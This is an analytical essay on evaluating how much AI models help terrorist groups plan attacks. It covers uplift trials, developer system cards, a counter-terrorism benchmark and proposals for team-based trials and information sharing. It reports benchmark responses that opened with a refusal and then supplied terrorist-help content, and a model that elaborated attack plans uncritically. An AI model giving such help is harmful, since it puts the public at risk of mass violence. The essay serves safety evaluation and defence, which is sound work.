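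This study had few participants for its number of questions. Ten people without a scientific background did most of the question sets, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific and programming experience did the longer computing tasks. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using AI. The novices must sometimes have asked poor questions, rejected good answers or failed to pass them on. Similarly, participants in the laboratory trial who used AI more were not detectably more successful at cell culture.

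### Plans written by experts

Planning trials fall between answering questions and doing the work. Participants write a plan for carrying out a complex project, and experts grade it.

The earliest uplift trials are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 RAND found little difference between biological attack plans written with AI and plans written with the internet alone. The same year OpenAI ran an exercise with 50 biology experts and 50 students, some of whom used GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, AI added 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Such trials were still rare the following July, when the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic. That trial used groups of eight to ten people and gave them up to two days.

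More recent trials have tested people with much more training. Anthropic reports one in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing the model's safety tests. Biologists with PhD-level training but no expertise in biological weapons had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure. Six used the internet alone, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. Procedures written with Mythos Preview earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for the internet-only group.

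The markers also counted critical failures, meaning errors that would each make the whole procedure fail. A plan could have up to 18. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. The best plan still had two, so none would have worked as written.

The drop from 6.6 to 4.3 errors wouldn't help someone who follows the plan only once, because they would fail either way, but a group that can keep trying would have fewer errors to find. That could save the group a great deal of work if each step gives its own feedback. The trial didn't measure how much, because participants handed in their plans without testing them. Anthropic acknowledges that there is a large gap between writing even a perfect plan and carrying it out.

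The biologists added little to what Mythos Preview could do alone. In five runs without a human partner, it averaged 4.0 critical failures. These runs are too few to show that the model does better alone, but they fit the finding that people often don't get the best results AI can produce.

In a second trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The markers judged no plan both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. They noticed that the model sometimes developed participants' unworkable ideas in detail without questioning them. The added detail could make a bad idea seem more credible and keep a persistent group working on it for months.

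Over a dozen specialists also tested the model, and the median specialist judged that it would save an expert meaningful time. Several said it helped most on subjects they knew least about. One warned that this might be an illusion, because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. The same doubt applies to former fighters' belief that AI improved their operations, although fighters can observe some results directly, such as whether a bomb went off.

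### What companies report now

Models have improved since the laboratory trial, and no one seems to have published a repeat of it with 2026 models. Recent system cards give the developers' overall judgements, which combine several kinds of tests and so can't be converted into a number like 1.4.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

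Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and no improvement on several weaknesses that had kept that model below the higher threshold. In June, Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, but said the conclusion was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

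These conclusions appear to conflict with the laboratory trial, in which novices with AI were no more likely to complete the central tasks. This is partly because the newer models are better, and partly because a company can treat a model as dangerous without having shown that it is. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic says it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold, and applies the safeguards anyway. That is a sensible way to handle a risk of mass casualties, but treating a model as having the capability does not mean that a trial has demonstrated it.

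The companies also choose their own baselines. Anthropic measures uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. Because this baseline stays fixed as AI spreads, the comparison measures AI's total contribution since then, but not how much worse the situation becomes when a company releases one more model and many good ones are already available.

OpenAI restricts its most specialised biology model to trusted organisations, including qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026). If the restriction holds, an armed group would have to rely on other models, so a trial using the specialised one would overstate what the group could gain.

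Some of the people companies worry about are trained scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This is evidence of possible misuse, not of uplift, but it suggests that trials on undergraduates could miss important users.

### A benchmark for terrorism

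Nearly all this research concerns biology, which has little to do with how ISWAP fights. Tech Against Terrorism's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark covers a much wider range of terrorist activity. Its first run tested 27 models, using almost 2,500 prompts according to the organisation's press release, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what someone could easily find with a web search.

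The figure of 2,500 seems to be the total for all the models. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point about the benchmark, refers to nearly 2,500 graded responses from the 27 models, or about 92 per model. The responses covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse that the organisation has listed.

Unlike many benchmarks, this one includes a counterfactual. For each prompt, an automated system ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person might find in a similar time. Graders then compared this with the model's answer. This is a better test than checking only whether the model refused. Full refusals made up 57% of responses, but another 15% opened with a refusal and then supplied the content.

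Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but a far smaller share in several other categories. The average refusal rate for all terrorist activity therefore depends heavily on which activities the testers include.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because it asked each question once, in English, with no follow-up. This is a reasonable claim about what models will provide, since a determined user would ask again. But the results are not a floor for uplift, the increase in what a group can achieve, which could be zero even when the model's answer is excellent.

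Benchmarks don't test whether users can recognise a wrong answer, carry out a plan or obtain what it requires. Mythos Preview, for example, scored 0.57 on virology questions on which experts averaged 0.22, yet every plan that biologists wrote with it contained critical failures.

The web search is also the wrong baseline for a group like ISWAP, which had plenty of other help. The benchmark would count an answer that goes well beyond a search engine as uplift, even though it might tell an experienced bomb-maker nothing new. The benchmark can also miss real uplift, because a vague answer that graders marked as no better than a search might be enough for an experienced team to work out the rest.

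*Guardrails Under Test* argues that small pieces of help, and encouragement, can add up over a long conversation. That is plausible, particularly for an isolated person already close to acting, but the benchmark used single questions, so it provides no evidence on this. The organisation also tracks more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted in terrorism or other mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. The count doesn't show how many of these attacks would have happened without AI.

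### Groups unlike the participants

The most obvious difference between a militant organisation and the people in these trials is that its members work together. Participants in both laboratory trials worked alone, whereas ISWAP's AI units could combine an engineer's judgement with a commander's knowledge of the target.

A group that needs only one success can have a good chance even if its members work separately and each has only around a 6% chance of succeeding. If 20 novices had worked separately in the Cambridge laboratory, each with the same chance of completing the central tasks as the trial's participants, the probability that at least one would finish would have been about 74% without AI and 66% with it. The difference between these figures means little, because it comes from a single extra finisher. The calculation assumes that somebody else has built and stocked the laboratory,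 and the trial's tasks were simpler than a real project, so the figures would not apply outside the trial.

The trials were also short. The Cambridge participants had up to 156 hours each over eight weeks, and Anthropic's biologists had 16 hours. An armed group can work on a problem for months or years, stopping to find equipment or recruit someone who knows more. The trials were too short to show whether the benefit of AI would grow or fade over that long.

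The trials also leave out another important factor, outside trainers. Both groups in the Cambridge trial received four hours of general training in using AI before they started, whereas foreign trainers reportedly visited ISWAP's camps repeatedly. Models working alone often beat the novices who used them, so better training might help people get more from the same model. Trainers could also make AI less useful if they can answer people's questions themselves.

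None of these human trials tested conventional attacks. Nobody has measured whether AI helps commanders plan better raids or mechanics repair captured equipment sooner. AI companies' tests for terrorism mostly check whether a model refuses to help. GNET (2026), an academic network that studies extremism and technology, reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, while Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention it as a scenario for testers. Neither company defines extremism in those cards. Tests of refusal don't measure whether a model's help would make an attack more likely to succeed.

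None of the trials exposed volunteers to injury, for good reason. Volunteers can leave whenever they like, and 25 of the 153 in Cambridge stopped early or missed too many sessions even though the work was safe and paid. A commander can order fighters to continue, though frightened people may learn badly and hide their mistakes. Because the trials had no injuries to count, they also provide no direct evidence about whether AI makes dangerous practice less deadly, the benefit one former fighter described to Juelich.

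## Evaluating uplift for persistent groups that accept losses

Evaluators could learn much more about groups like ISWAP without putting anyone in danger. Some changes would take almost no extra work, because evaluators would only have to write down more about the attacker they have in mind. Others would need several times as many participants, or would require companies and governments to share information they now keep private.

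### The attacker a test represents

Zhang found that company safety policies mostly describe the attacker with a short label. Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to "a non-subject matter expert". Anthropic mentions groups as well as individuals, and Meta mentions small cells. Magic, an AI start-up, gives the most specific description. It describes a talented computer science undergraduate spending three months and $1 million of computing on a cyberattack, but doesn't specify how many failures the student would tolerate.

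These policies are vague about much else too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 16% for identifying risks, which includes modelling how a risk turns into harm. The scores reflect only published commitments, so a company may do more in practice.

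Zhang's remedy is a form that evaluators fill in before a test. Its six rows cover skill with AI, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, and each has four or five levels. ISWAP would probably reach the top level for organisation (at least a hundred members) and time (at least six months), even if its skill with AI was modest.

So would the Provisional IRA, yet it moved away from a technique that was killing its own bombers, while ISWAP reportedly carried on through eighteen deaths. Two groups can therefore look alike on these rows and react to fatal accidents in opposite ways. The form covers persistence only indirectly, through size and time, and has no row for the losses attackers will accept, perhaps because it describes their capabilities.

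Evaluators could add that row, because Zhang designed the form to take new ones. It might record how many failures of a given kind a group would accept before stopping. The row would be hard to fill in, because nobody knows the number in advance and it would depend on whether the group stood to lose a recruit on a motorcycle or its only engineer. A range for each task would be more realistic than a single level for the whole group.

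Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, turned wording like Amazon's into a test. The team, which included Amazon staff, had 527 non-experts plan attacks on paper, with or without an unreleased model, and had 67 specialists grade the plans. In three of the four weapon domains, participants were required to have taken at least one college-level course in a relevant subject, but those with a major or minor in it were excluded. The researchers counted uplift as material only if AI improved both new and existing plans, by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the grading scale. They found material uplift in one domain, and developers added safeguards and retested before wider release.

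Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more expertise because they could already pose a threat without AI. That makes sense for measuring whom a model newly enables. But engineers reportedly read the chatbots' answers for ISWAP, and the study would have excluded them. Most of the scenarios also involved one attacker working alone. Participants received a profile of the attacker's life and motives to help them play the part, but no score depended on how long he would keep trying or what he would risk.

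The same framework's reliability criterion compares the specialists' estimates of a plan's chance of success with how often known plots of that kind succeeded. This is a sensible standard for someone with one chance, but a group that could try twenty times might accept much worse odds.

### How many people a trial needs

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that the number of people in a trial's AI group should be about 1 divided by the chance that the attacker would stop using the AI after a failed attempt. Their example is a highly dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of stopping, which implies at least 100 people (1 ÷ 0.01). By the same rule, a 5% chance implies 20 people (1 ÷ 0.05).

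An attacker who never succeeded and had a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would make 100 attempts on average. A method that works once in a hundred attempts is nearly useless to someone who tries once, but it could well work for this attacker. A trial in which 20 people each tried the method once would have an 82% chance of recording no successes. With 100 people, the chance of at least one success would be 63%.

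| Chance of giving up after a failure | People the rule suggests | Chance of seeing a success that is equally rare | People needed to raise that chance to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 67% | 14 |
| 5% | 20 | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 299 |

The rule is therefore better read as a minimum. To be fairly sure of seeing a rare success, an evaluator would need about three times as many people.

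It also treats a hundred people trying once as equivalent to one person trying a hundred times, which ignores learning, the main reason to worry about persistent groups. Someone on a fiftieth attempt has seen 49 failures, while everyone in the trial is a beginner. The rule further assumes that the chance of giving up stays constant, but commanders might become readier to stop after a tenth death, or less ready because they have already lost so many. It covers only attackers who choose to stop, but a group can also be forced to stop if it runs out of people or loses its training ground.

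Nobody knows the chance for ISWAP. If each of the eighteen deaths had carried a 5% chance of ending the practice, the group would have had a 40% chance of getting through all of them. If each had carried a 1% chance, it would have had an 83% chance. The trench episode is compatible with either figure, and so with a trial of 20 people or of 100. Crashes that killed nobody were failures too, and counting them would make the lower figure more plausible. On the other hand, researchers are less likely to hear about groups that gave up after two deaths.

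A trial large enough to produce a rare success may still be too small to measure uplift. The Cambridge laboratory trial had 77 people in its AI group, and its results could not rule out a doubling of the success rate. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept this limit and acknowledge that there is no objective method for choosing the best sample size. Their own AI group had five people, the size their rule gives for an attacker with a 20% chance of giving up.

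### Where losses enter a risk model

Trials estimate how much AI changes someone's chance of success. Harm depends on more than that, so *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* separates four factors. In simplified form:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

Separating them matters because each needs different evidence and can change without the others. A laboratory trial, for example, does not measure how many groups exist or how often they attack.

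Casualty tolerance matters mainly because it lets a group make more attempts. The same gain per attack produces more extra successes for a group that attacks often, and AI can also change how often it attacks. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 5% to 10% for a group that makes ten attacks a year. Its average rises from 0.5 successes a year to 1. If encouragement from the AI also led the group to make fifteen attacks, it would average 1.5, and a trial that measured only the chance of success would miss the increase from 1 to 1.5.

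An attempt in this formula is an attack, but ISWAP's riders died while practicing. Practice affects the chance that the group has learned the skill by the time it attacks, so a model of such a group should count practice attempts and attacks separately. It should also subtract members who die, since a group that loses its best riders in training may attack less often or less well.

Averages can hide persistent groups. Imagine one group that makes ten attacks a year with a 10% chance of success each, and another that makes two with a 2% chance. Together they would be expected to succeed 1.04 times a year. Giving both groups the average number of attacks (six) and the average chance of success (6%) would predict only 0.72 successes. If the groups that try most often are also the most skilled, treating every group as average underestimates the number of successful attacks, so evaluators should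 model persistent groups separately.

Experts know least about the factors that matter most for these groups. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the models, discussed them, and then estimated again. Their figures for AI's effect on quantities, including the number of attempts, varied much more than their figures for probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while the number of attacks has no such limit. The models also concern cyberattacks, in which a failed attempt seldom injures the attacker, so they don't estimate how deaths change the number of attempts.

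### Recording what happens after a failure

The easiest way to improve existing trials would be to publish the share of participants who had succeeded after each attempt and the number who had stopped trying. Researchers who allow repeated attempts already collect most of this data.

In the Los Alamos pilot, the effect of a second attempt on the AI group's lead depended on how success was defined. The paper's text leaves the count unclear, but its table of individual results shows that two more people in the internet group and one more in the AI group completed all the steps on the second attempt. This reduced the AI group's lead from 40 percentage points to 20. If success instead means that the final laboratory test detected the product, the lead stayed at 20 points. Ten people are too few for either pattern to mean much, but the same table from a trial of several hundred would be very informative.

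Zhang asks whether a benchmark score based on five tries or one based on a hundred better represents a given attacker. Such scores usually count a task as solved if any try succeeds. Running a model many times costs little compared with recruiting people, so evaluators could report both. But both scores count the model's attempts rather than the group's. If only one of a hundred answers is right, they are useful only to someone who can identify it, perhaps by testing them.

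The trial described earlier would vary both AI advice and the number of attempts to see whether they are complements or substitutes. It would be expensive because it has to measure a difference between two differences, which takes about four times as many participants as measuring a single difference equally precisely. A trial the size of the Cambridge one would need about 600 people instead of 153.

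Chan and colleagues recommend measuring recovery from failure separately. Researchers could do this by giving every participant the same failed attempt at a harmless task, with a planted fault, and seeing who finds and fixes it. In an ordinary trial, by contrast, the weakest participants also have the worst failures to recover from. For whole tasks, Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest dividing a procedure into segments and letting people start each one even if they failed the one before, so that an early mistake does not hide how they would have done later.

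Gupta and colleagues came close to measuring recovery, because one group spent a day planning without AI and a second day revising the plan with it. But nobody had tried out the plans, so these participants were revising without knowing how their plans would fail. No group spent a second day working without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the four extra hours of work. The rule that AI must also improve new plans guards against mistaking this for material uplift. Still, a trial about persistence would need a group that returns without AI, to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of another try.

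Trials would resemble ISWAP more closely if they tested teams. Zhang recommends several sessions with divided roles when the assumed attacker is an organisation. Researchers could let only one person consult the AI while the others do the task and report what went wrong, which is the arrangement former members described. They could also simulate training losses by replacing a member with a beginner after each failure. If teams with AI kept improving despite the replacements and teams without it did not, that would be evidence that AI helps groups retain lessons after losing the people who learned them.

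The main difficulty is again the number of participants needed. Members of a team affect each other's results, so researchers have to compare teams instead of individuals, and a hundred people in teams of five provide only twenty results. Replacing team members would require still more people.

### Putting a price on failure

Researchers may not expose people in a trial to the dangers that a casualty-tolerant group would accept. Gupta and colleagues say researchers cannot let anyone carry out the attack plans, and they treat this as a permanent limit on such research. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first even for harmless laboratory work. They want observers to watch throughout, and they want tasks in which no likely mistake could produce anything hazardous.

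Researchers can still penalize failure in a trial. Participants might start with a bonus and lose part of it whenever an attempt fails, or they might lose time or their place in the team. Researchers could vary the size of the penalty at random. If AI prevented more failures when the penalty was large, that would suggest people use advice more carefully when they have more to lose. The penalties would have to stay modest. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that payment can attract people who care mainly about the money, and that it must not be large enough to pressure anyone.

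Losing $50 in a trial is very different from watching a friend die. Fear might make a rider brake too soon, in which case a trial would overstate how well a group learns. Commitment has the opposite effect, making a trial understate learning, since a believer may keep going long after a student would quit. Coercion can bias the result either way. Because these errors differ in direction and their sizes are unknown, evaluators can't correct for them by adding a fixed margin.

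The objection rules out using such trials to predict how many deaths a group would accept. Past conflicts and former members are better evidence on that. The objection is weaker against using the trials to test whether a beginner can use notes someone else left behind, or whether advice reduces the number of attempts a task takes. Fear and commitment still affect these results, but skill and the quality of the feedback probably matter more.

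### Evidence from real groups

Juelich's study raises the question of whether safeguards hold against what HSToday calls "trained networks with technical support and multiple accounts". Existing tests mostly don't answer it. The terrorism benchmark described earlier sent each question once, with no follow-up. A more realistic test would give a team of specialists several weeks, along with training and technical support.

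Such a test has drawbacks. Outsiders could not check many of the results, because companies would have to keep them secret to avoid giving attackers a list of weaknesses. And as Juelich told the Washington Examiner, "We are only as strong as the weakest one," so one company's good result would not protect anyone from another company's model.

Heath (2026) points out in *Closing the Gap* that the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not treat terrorism as a separate risk. OpenAI's mentions terrorists only in connection with weapons such as chemical or biological ones. Heath recommends regular exercises in which specialists play terrorists trying to misuse a model, and a permanent system for collecting, checking and sharing intelligence about how terrorists use AI. He does this kind of testing for OpenAI and Anthropic, so he has an interest in the first proposal,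 but he is right that one-off exercises go out of date quickly.

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes a US centre where AI companies and intelligence agencies would pool what they know. Companies would share information, including high-risk prompts and the models' answers. The centre's staff would write risk assessments and run classified tests of models. Such a centre might be able to establish whether ISWAP's commanders went back to the chatbot after the first crashes in the trench episode.

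Hersman acknowledges several obstacles. Companies may breach competition law by pooling information, or export controls by passing on findings related to weapons, so staying silent can be safer. Security clearances take a long time, and the cleared staff would be a small group of US citizens. To protect civil liberties, companies would not hand over identifiable user logs, and the centre would stay separate from law enforcement. These protections are reasonable, but they would make it harder to link a conversation to a particular group, which estimating ISWAP's uplift would require.

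The centre would also start with biological risks, and Hersman would add other subjects later. Motorcycle assaults in Nigeria would probably be a low priority. Even if the centre covered them, its records would have gaps, because Boko Haram used Chinese chatbots as well as American ones and a US centre could not expect data from Chinese companies. A group that runs a downloaded model on its own computer leaves no company records.

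Other channels are narrower. Cybersecurity Dive describes a planned centre through which companies would share information about AI security threats to critical infrastructure. A bill described in U.S. *House Report 119-373* would have the Department of Homeland Security assess terrorists' use of generative AI, using information from state and city intelligence centres. Heath notes that a proposed law of this kind would monitor the threat without requiring developers to test anything.

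The legal basis for sharing is also fragile. Hersman models the protections her centre would need on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) reported in March that Congress had let that law's authorization lapse twice in five months and had then passed only short extensions. A company deciding whether to hand over sensitive records would want longer-lasting protection.

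A much smaller arrangement might be enough to study uplift. A researcher with a former member's account of one episode could give an AI company the approximate date, place and subject, and the company could search its records. It would report only whether it found a matching conversation, how specific the advice was, and whether the users came back after a failure. The company might have deleted records from 2024, and a search based on an uncertain date could match the wrong users, so an independent reviewer would need to check any match. But a few confirmed cases would provide evidence that no trial with volunteers can supply on whether groups use AI to learn from failed attempts.
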